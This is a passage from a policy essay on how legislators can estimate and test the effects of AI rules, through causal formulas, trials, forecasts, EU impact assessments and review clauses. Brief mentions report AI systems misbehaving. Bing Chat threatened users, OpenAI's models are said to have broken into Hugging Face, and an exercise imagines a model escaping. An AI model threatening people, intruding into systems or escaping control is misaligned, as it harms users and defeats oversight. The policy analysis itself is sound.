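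The list of evasions will never be complete, and some entries will be far-fetched. A rule that tries to block all of them may become too long for honest companies to follow. Sponsors should concentrate on evasions that would cost a company little and that it could defend in public, since those are the ones a reputable company might use.

### A lever closer to the injury

Sponsors should also compare their lever with one that acts nearer the moment of harm, which in impersonation fraud is usually the payment. A bank could hold an unusually large transfer to a new recipient for a day and call the customer. The hold would apply whether the fraudster used a commercial voice-cloning tool, a downloadable model or no AI at all, so the pathway share would be much higher and switching voice tools would not help the fraudster.

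Suppose that 80% of losses go through bank transfers, the rule binds the banks that handle 70% of these, and half of those losses involve banks that hold transfers effectively. If fraudsters move 30% of the blocked activity to other payment methods, and 60% of the remaining losses still happen because customers insist on paying, the rule prevents about 7.8% of losses. That is more than twice the consent check's 3.4%, and more than forty times the 0.17% that the check prevents with a pathway share of 1%. These inputs are also invented, but several would have to be far too optimistic for the holds to prevent less than 0.17%.

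Some evidence supports acting late. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. The FBI says this has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Spread over two years, that would be about $250 million a year, or 3.5% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to such scams in 2025. But the FBI is estimating the effect of its own operation, and the estimate depends on how much victims would have lost without the warning, which nobody can observe.

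Levers near the injury have their own weaknesses. Fraudsters can avoid banks by sending a courier to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $312 million. Holding transfers also delays many honest customers, some of whom need to pay urgently. Some harms have no good late lever. Once a sexual deepfake has reached a victim's family, it is too late to prevent the humiliation, so the only useful lever may be one earlier in the chain.

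### Causal models of AI rules

Multiplying five fractions is a very simple causal model, and some researchers want governments to build more elaborate ones. Paz proposes using structural causal models, in which each equation describes how one quantity depends on its causes. For the consent check, one equation could give the price of a clone, another the number of fraudsters who use one at that price, and a third the amount their victims lose. To represent the rule, the analyst changes only the price equation and recalculates. Unlike the formula, such a model can include joint causes and levers that support each other.

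Paz also recommends agent-based simulation, in which a computer program represents many individual companies, users or fraudsters, each following its own rules of behaviour. Such a simulation could show fraudsters gradually moving to the laxest service as others tighten their checks. Paz presents these simulations as a way to discover unintended consequences, not to predict what will happen. That limit is sensible because the programmer decides how readily the simulated fraudsters switch services, so the simulation can't supply an estimate of displacement if nobody has measured it.

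Paz argues more broadly that rules based on risk categories cannot manage harms in complex systems, but this goes further than the evidence. Paz says the paper's invented hiring example reflects a pattern seen repeatedly, but doesn't document a case. The data in Paz's companion paper are about university dropouts, not AI firms. Adaptation can also reduce harm, as it did when insurance requirements in Texas shifted oil production to firms with better environmental records.

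Another framework has at least been tried on real AI policy. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) ask four questions of any policy document: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. They also ask which later law, budget or contract will enforce each promise. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026, and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. They found that North Carolina's state agencies already had to keep track of their own AI systems, but the procedures for challenging an AI-influenced decision were still only advisory. One document tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says it gives them no enforceable right.

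The framework is useful for finding a step in the chain that nobody has been assigned to carry out. Such gaps are common. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. But the four questions cover whether people can complain and get a correction, not whether fewer people are harmed in the first place. The framework also doesn't estimate the size of any link, and the trial didn't test whether the framework's diagnosis leads to better rules.

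No government seems to have used a structural causal model to design an AI rule, published the prediction and later compared it with what happened. Until one does, there is little reason to think an elaborate model would predict better than the five-link formula, and legislators would find it harder to check. Elaborate models are most likely to be worth the extra effort where the formula clearly fails, such as when two levers work only in combination.

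## Trials, forecasts and impact assessments before a law is passed

After using the formula to find which guess matters most, a law's sponsors can often test that guess before the vote. But each kind of test examines only some of the links in the chain, and companies or criminals may behave differently once a rule applies to them.

### Experiments on users and platforms

Many proposals to restrict AI models assume that a chatbot would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested part of this assumption by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several chatbots, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group had completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5.2% of the chatbot group (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and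 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

Those percentages represent five and four people, respectively. With numbers this small, the true success rate for chatbot users could be from about 2% to 13%, so the trial ruled out a huge benefit but not a doubling. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

A randomised trial is the most trustworthy way to find out whether a link holds on average. But this trial's result applies to the models of summer 2025, and today's are far more capable. A legislature that wanted to rely on it would need someone to keep repeating the trial as models improve.

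Platforms can test a measure on their own users before a law requires it. In 2021, TikTok tested a warning on videos that fact-checkers could not verify, along with a prompt asking users whether they wanted to share them. It reported that sharing fell by 24%. That warning was about accuracy, and no platform seems to have published a similar trial of AI labels. A platform could randomly vary how many of the AI images in people's feeds carry a label, to find out whether labelling only some of them makes the unlabelled fakes more believable. The platform would decide which results to publish, and its data would not show whether users sent the same content through another app.

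### Test purchases and old cases

Mystery shoppers can check how well a voluntary scheme works before a legislature makes it compulsory. The Consumer Reports test of voice-cloning services did this for consent checks. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it for companies that make DNA to order, many of which voluntarily screen their customers and orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, the researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The suppliers broke no law, and a fragment is harmless by itself, but the result suggests that a rule requiring only "screening" would change little.

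A result with no failures should be read more cautiously. If a service refuses all ten of a tester's attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The tester would need about 60 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Test purchases also measure only compliance, so they can't show what criminals do after a refusal.

Drafters can also apply a proposed rule to past models or incidents, which takes little effort. Before California adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025, legislators could have compared it with Epoch AI's public list of models. The list showed no model from OpenAI or Google above the threshold, partly because some estimates were missing.

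Lawmakers can test a reporting duty on past incidents in the same way. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Under the EU's current definition of a serious incident, Microsoft would not have had to report the threats, because nobody was seriously harmed. Anyone who had tried the definition on this case would have noticed the gap years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. However, such tests assume that companies would have behaved the same way under the rule, and a developer that knows the threshold may train its next model to stay just below it.

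### Sandboxes and tabletop exercises

In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from fines. The AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox, but the EU has moved the deadline to August 2027, according to Your AI Reference. Spain began early, choosing 12 high-risk AI systems for a pilot in 2025.

Sandboxes can show whether a rule is clear enough to follow and what it costs. They are poor at showing whether it prevents harm, because participants volunteer and know that the regulator is watching. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act proposed counting the sandbox-approved projects that companies then put on the market, as a measure of investment and innovation, not safety. British experience with financial sandboxes, which the assessment cites, has a similar focus. The best-known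 study found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, which is little evidence of how their customers fared.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials and companies act out their response to an invented emergency. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise on an attack involving an AI system, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A second exercise followed, and the agency used both to write a guide to sharing information voluntarily. Exercises are good at revealing steps that nobody is responsible for. A short exercise about an escaped model might have shown European officials that they would learn of the escape from a company's blog. But participants know that sharing bad news in an exercise won't hurt their company's share price, so their willingness to share it is weak evidence of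 what they would do in a real emergency.

### Forecasts that depend on the policy

For rare catastrophes, researchers can ask experts how likely the event is with and without a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put such questions to 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

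| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, the two measures together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 90%. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would save 850 lives a year on average. But the estimate depends on what the experts were told to assume. The safeguards included keeping the most advanced models' weights private, but downloadable models are only months behind. The experts were also told to assume that major economies legally required screening, and they had to guess how well companies would comply.

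Forecasters have also underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test of laboratory skills and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Most of the institute's participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the Active Site trial, their median guess was that 27% of the chatbot group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and experienced forecasters did best, with 16%. A policy analyst who treats a high score on a written test as evidence that AI will help beginners in the laboratory is likely to overestimate that help too.

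A median can also hide wide disagreement. In the survey for the trial, a quarter of the participants put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The trial's result lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but it narrowed the range of forecasts. Letting participants see each other's forecasts also narrowed the range. Combining a small trial with a forecast therefore seems more useful than either alone.

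AI models can now make some of these predictions cheaply. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that the models' forecasts of experimental results were much better than assuming no effect or the average effect from other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for results that were harder to predict. Such forecasts could help a legislative office choose which of twenty draft notices to test in a trial. The paper gives weaker support for using models to predict how fraudsters will adapt, because few economists have run experiments on fraudsters.

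Simulation results also need careful interpretation because they depend on the inputs chosen. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes searching for good combinations of AI policies by weighing a language model's estimates of the harm they would prevent, experts' estimates of their cost, and the preferences of members of the public. It presents the results as a guide to which policies deserve further assessment. In another simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the programmers set a regulator's audit to slow a developer's research by 15% for three rounds.

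### Learning from earlier laws

Sponsors can often find an older law that relied on the same mechanism as their bill. Political scientists use process tracing to work out whether such a law caused what followed. They check a causal explanation against detailed evidence from a single case, and two tests are especially useful. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that should exist if the explanation is right, and failing to find it counts heavily against the explanation. A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very hard to account for otherwise, so finding it nearly proves the explanation.

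The American sesame law, after which more products listed the ingredient, is a useful comparison for AI disclosure rules. One explanation is that some companies found it easier to add a little sesame and declare it than to keep their bakeries free of it. Recipes did change after Congress passed the law in 2021, as this explanation requires. That is only a hoop test, which an explanation must pass but which doesn't confirm it, because tastes might have changed too. The smoking gun was a company's own statement. Olive Garden, a restaurant chain, said it was adding a small amount of sesame flour to its breadsticks because of possible cross-contamination at the bakery.

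Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should count. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst is initially 50% confident in an explanation. The hoop evidence would turn up 95% of the time if the explanation is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. The smoking gun would turn up 30% of the time if the explanation is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong.

| Evidence | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
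|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 97% | 41% |

A lack of direct evidence of a company's motive proves little, since companies rarely write down their motives where outsiders can read them. Process tracing also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The breadstick case shows that a disclosure duty can make a company change its product for the worse, but not how many AI developers would respond to one with vague or excessive warnings.

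### Formal impact assessments

Governments have official procedures for predicting a law's effects. In the EU, the Commission compares several options in an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the draft. According to the European Commission, a proposal normally needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before it can go forward. The Board does send assessments back, and it gave a negative second opinion on the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act before letting it proceed (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2026).

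In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and a White House office reviews the estimates. The order does not bind Congress or state legislatures, so it did not apply to any of the state laws on frontier models, training data or companion chatbots. Many states have instead relied on special committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of those committees' reports, found that industry had a disproportionate voice and that the reports hardly discussed slowing or refusing the adoption of AI.

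### The 2021 assessment of the AI Act

The Commission compared a voluntary label, separate laws for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems, and binding rules for all AI. It chose the high-risk rules, plus voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

The European Commission estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system that took €170,000 to develop, which it rounded to 4–5%. Applying that percentage to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025 gives about €3 billion in compliance costs. If only 5 to 15% of systems were high-risk, the total would be between €100 million and €500 million.

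The Commission made no comparable calculation of the harm prevented. It reasoned that requirements for training data would help reduce discrimination in recruitment, and that checks before sale would make violations much less likely. It scored each option with plus signs, but did not test either mechanism on actual employers or products. The effect of the data requirements is doubtful, because a representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model. The summary of benefits attached to the opinion of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable".

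The Board had rejected an earlier version in December 2020, partly because the draft did not link the options closely enough to the problems. It approved the revised version in March 2021, when its main remaining complaint was about the costs. Outside scholars were less satisfied. In *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) found that the high-risk rules did not reflect the views gathered in the Commission's two public consultations. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the final Act for its limited use of evidence and for not weighing risks against benefits.

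The Commission could have counted the people affected even if, as it could fairly argue, nobody can put a price on a violated right. For example, it could have estimated how many qualified applicants biased software rejects each year and how many of them the rules would help. It could also have calculated how much harm the law would need to prevent to justify its cost. At an illustrative €5 million per death avoided, a law costing €500 million a year would need to prevent 100 deaths a year or an equivalent amount of other harm. Readers could then have judged whether that was plausible.

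The Commission's impact assessment did not cover the compute threshold, which did not exist yet, and none of its options included a special regime for general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) records that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed its version of the Act in December 2022 and that Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. The negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. By then, the Commission's figure of €170,000 for an average AI system was a poor guide to models that cost tens of millions to train.

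Parliament and the Council could each have assessed their own changes. The OECD noted in 2021 that Parliament had a department for this and that the Council had developed the capacity but never used it. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the threshold before it was adopted. This is a weakness in the procedure, because the Commission tests the first draft most thoroughly but negotiators can add major provisions in the last weeks.

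To monitor the Act, the Commission proposed to judge safety by the number of serious incidents that companies report, with fewer counting as better. But that number will also be low if companies don't report incidents or if "serious incident" is defined narrowly.

### How accurate are such assessments?

The best evidence on the accuracy of forecasts comes from American environmental and workplace rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions with later findings for 28 rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. Their estimates of cost per unit, such as the price of removing a tonne of pollution, were much more accurate. The totals were often too high because fewer companies complied than expected, or because the agencies had misjudged what would have happened without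 the rule. In those cases the estimated benefits were probably too high as well.

In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed agencies' predictions of both costs and benefits for 47 rules. It judged that agencies had predicted the ratio of benefits to costs accurately for 11 rules, overestimated it for 22 and underestimated it for 14. Harrington re-examined the evidence a year later and found no clear bias in the ratio, because agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits. Both reviews could cover only rules that someone had studied after they took effect, and those rules may not be typical.

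For AI laws, estimates of how well companies will comply deserve more distrust than estimates of what compliance will cost. The Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system may turn out to be about right even if its assumption that companies will correctly classify and check their own systems proves wrong. Errors are also likely to be larger for AI than for smokestacks, because the effects of AI requirements are less well understood than the effect of a filter on smoke.

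### How much evidence to demand

Researchers disagree about what a government should do when the evidence is this thin. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that policymakers should give great weight to rigorous evidence and scientific agreement. Health officials grade studies by quality before relying on them, and climate scientists have an international panel that states its confidence in each finding. AI policy has no established process for reaching agreement, so Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to start one.

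Bommasani and others who favour evidence-based AI policy want governments to act rather than wait. They recommend testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards, and protecting independent researchers from legal threats. They also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and to prefer measures supported by good evidence.

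A 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the research money comes from the firms that a law would regulate. They note that five of the 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. They also worry about how people use the demand for evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

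"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. It argues that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures and finds that in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the UK only one. California's experience fits the distinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires publication and reporting.

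The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Both recommend disclosure, outside testing and incident reports, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about timing, because a government that waits for evidence only companies hold may never get it. Some worry that companies will avoid investigating dangers for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit, but Casper and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a company can't protect itself by not writing documents the law requires.

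But they are too confident that process rules have little downside. Two such rules, New York's bias audits and California's training-data summaries, have produced very little usable evidence. One of the 15 measures is labelling AI-generated content, which in one Chinese experiment made true health advice less credible. Even when a rule is meant to produce information, someone needs to check that the information will be good enough to use.

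### Harms that allow no trial

Neither position deals adequately with a catastrophe that could happen only once. A strict demand for evidence fails because the catastrophe itself would be the proof, and a good record so far is only weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it exploded. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

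Process rules, such as a register of large models, don't stop anyone from releasing a model's weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. To prevent that, a government needs a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules.

A legislature can still compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a model's weights private for a year costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing them has a 1% chance of leading to $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is $500 million, and the delay isn't worthwhile. A tenfold change in the probability reverses the decision here, and the forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 200, so even a cautious legislature needs evidence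 about the probability.

If a government delays the release of an AI system and tests after six months are reassuring, the regulator can end the delay early, whereas nobody can undo a release. This is a good reason for a temporary restriction, provided that someone uses the time to run the tests. Otherwise the legislature will have the same debate a year later with no new facts.

Researchers can't test a catastrophe directly, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to it. The Active Site trial measured whether chatbots help novices, and the MIT orders tested whether DNA suppliers screen their customers' requests. Some measures are worth adopting under almost any forecast. Better screening of DNA orders would help against attackers whether they use a textbook or a chatbot, so the case for it doesn't depend on settling how dangerous AI is.

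### Rules that can change

Legislators who have to act on weak evidence can include provisions in the law for correcting it later. The mildest is a review date. The European Commission planned to evaluate the AI Act five years after it began to apply, and the final text contains several review clauses.

A review clause requires a report but doesn't require anyone to act on it. The EU's 1985 directive on product liability called for a report every five years. The first four led to no general reform, although an amendment in 1999 extended the directive to farm produce. The work that led to the new directive in 2024 began with the fifth report, in 2018. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office examined nine agencies that had reviewed their rules more than 1,300 times between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, and agencies acted more often after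 reviews they had chosen to do.

Parts of the AI Act were rewritten before anyone could measure how the original worked. Parliament voted for the revision on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the revision postponed some duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028 and added the ban on nudifiers. The pressure for these changes came from companies that wanted simpler rules and from the Grok scandal, not from a scheduled review.

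An expiry clause is stronger because the law ends unless legislators renew it. That forces a decision, but not necessarily one based on evidence. Congress let the US ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, after ten years, although researchers still could not say reliably how it had affected gun violence. Legislators can also extend the deadline. In 2024 the EU added 20 months to temporary rules that let messaging services scan for child abuse images, because it had not agreed on permanent ones. Expiry suits a burdensome restriction better than a basic protection, since opponents can end a protection by blocking its renewal.

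Adjustable thresholds let an agency correct a number without a new law, but the European Commission has had this power over the EU compute threshold for years without using it. California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A better design would specify in advance what happens when evidence arrives, so that people who disagree about when that will be can still agree on the rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying plans to observable events, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks without help. A law could say that a duty starts when independent testers observe a certain ability, and lapses if they find that freely available tools provide the same help.

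Rules that can change after a law is passed make planning harder. In 2020 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty. Fixed dates for changes and a notice period would help, but regulators would react more slowly.

All of these methods need data, and the most useful data can often be collected only before the law takes effect. New York could have paid for matched job applications before July 2023 and then brought employers under its audit law in two groups, chosen by lottery, a year apart. Researchers could have compared the groups during that year. The drawback is that some applicants would have waited a year longer for any protection the law provided. A legislature that does this also needs to fund the study in the same bill and require publication of the results before the vote on renewal.
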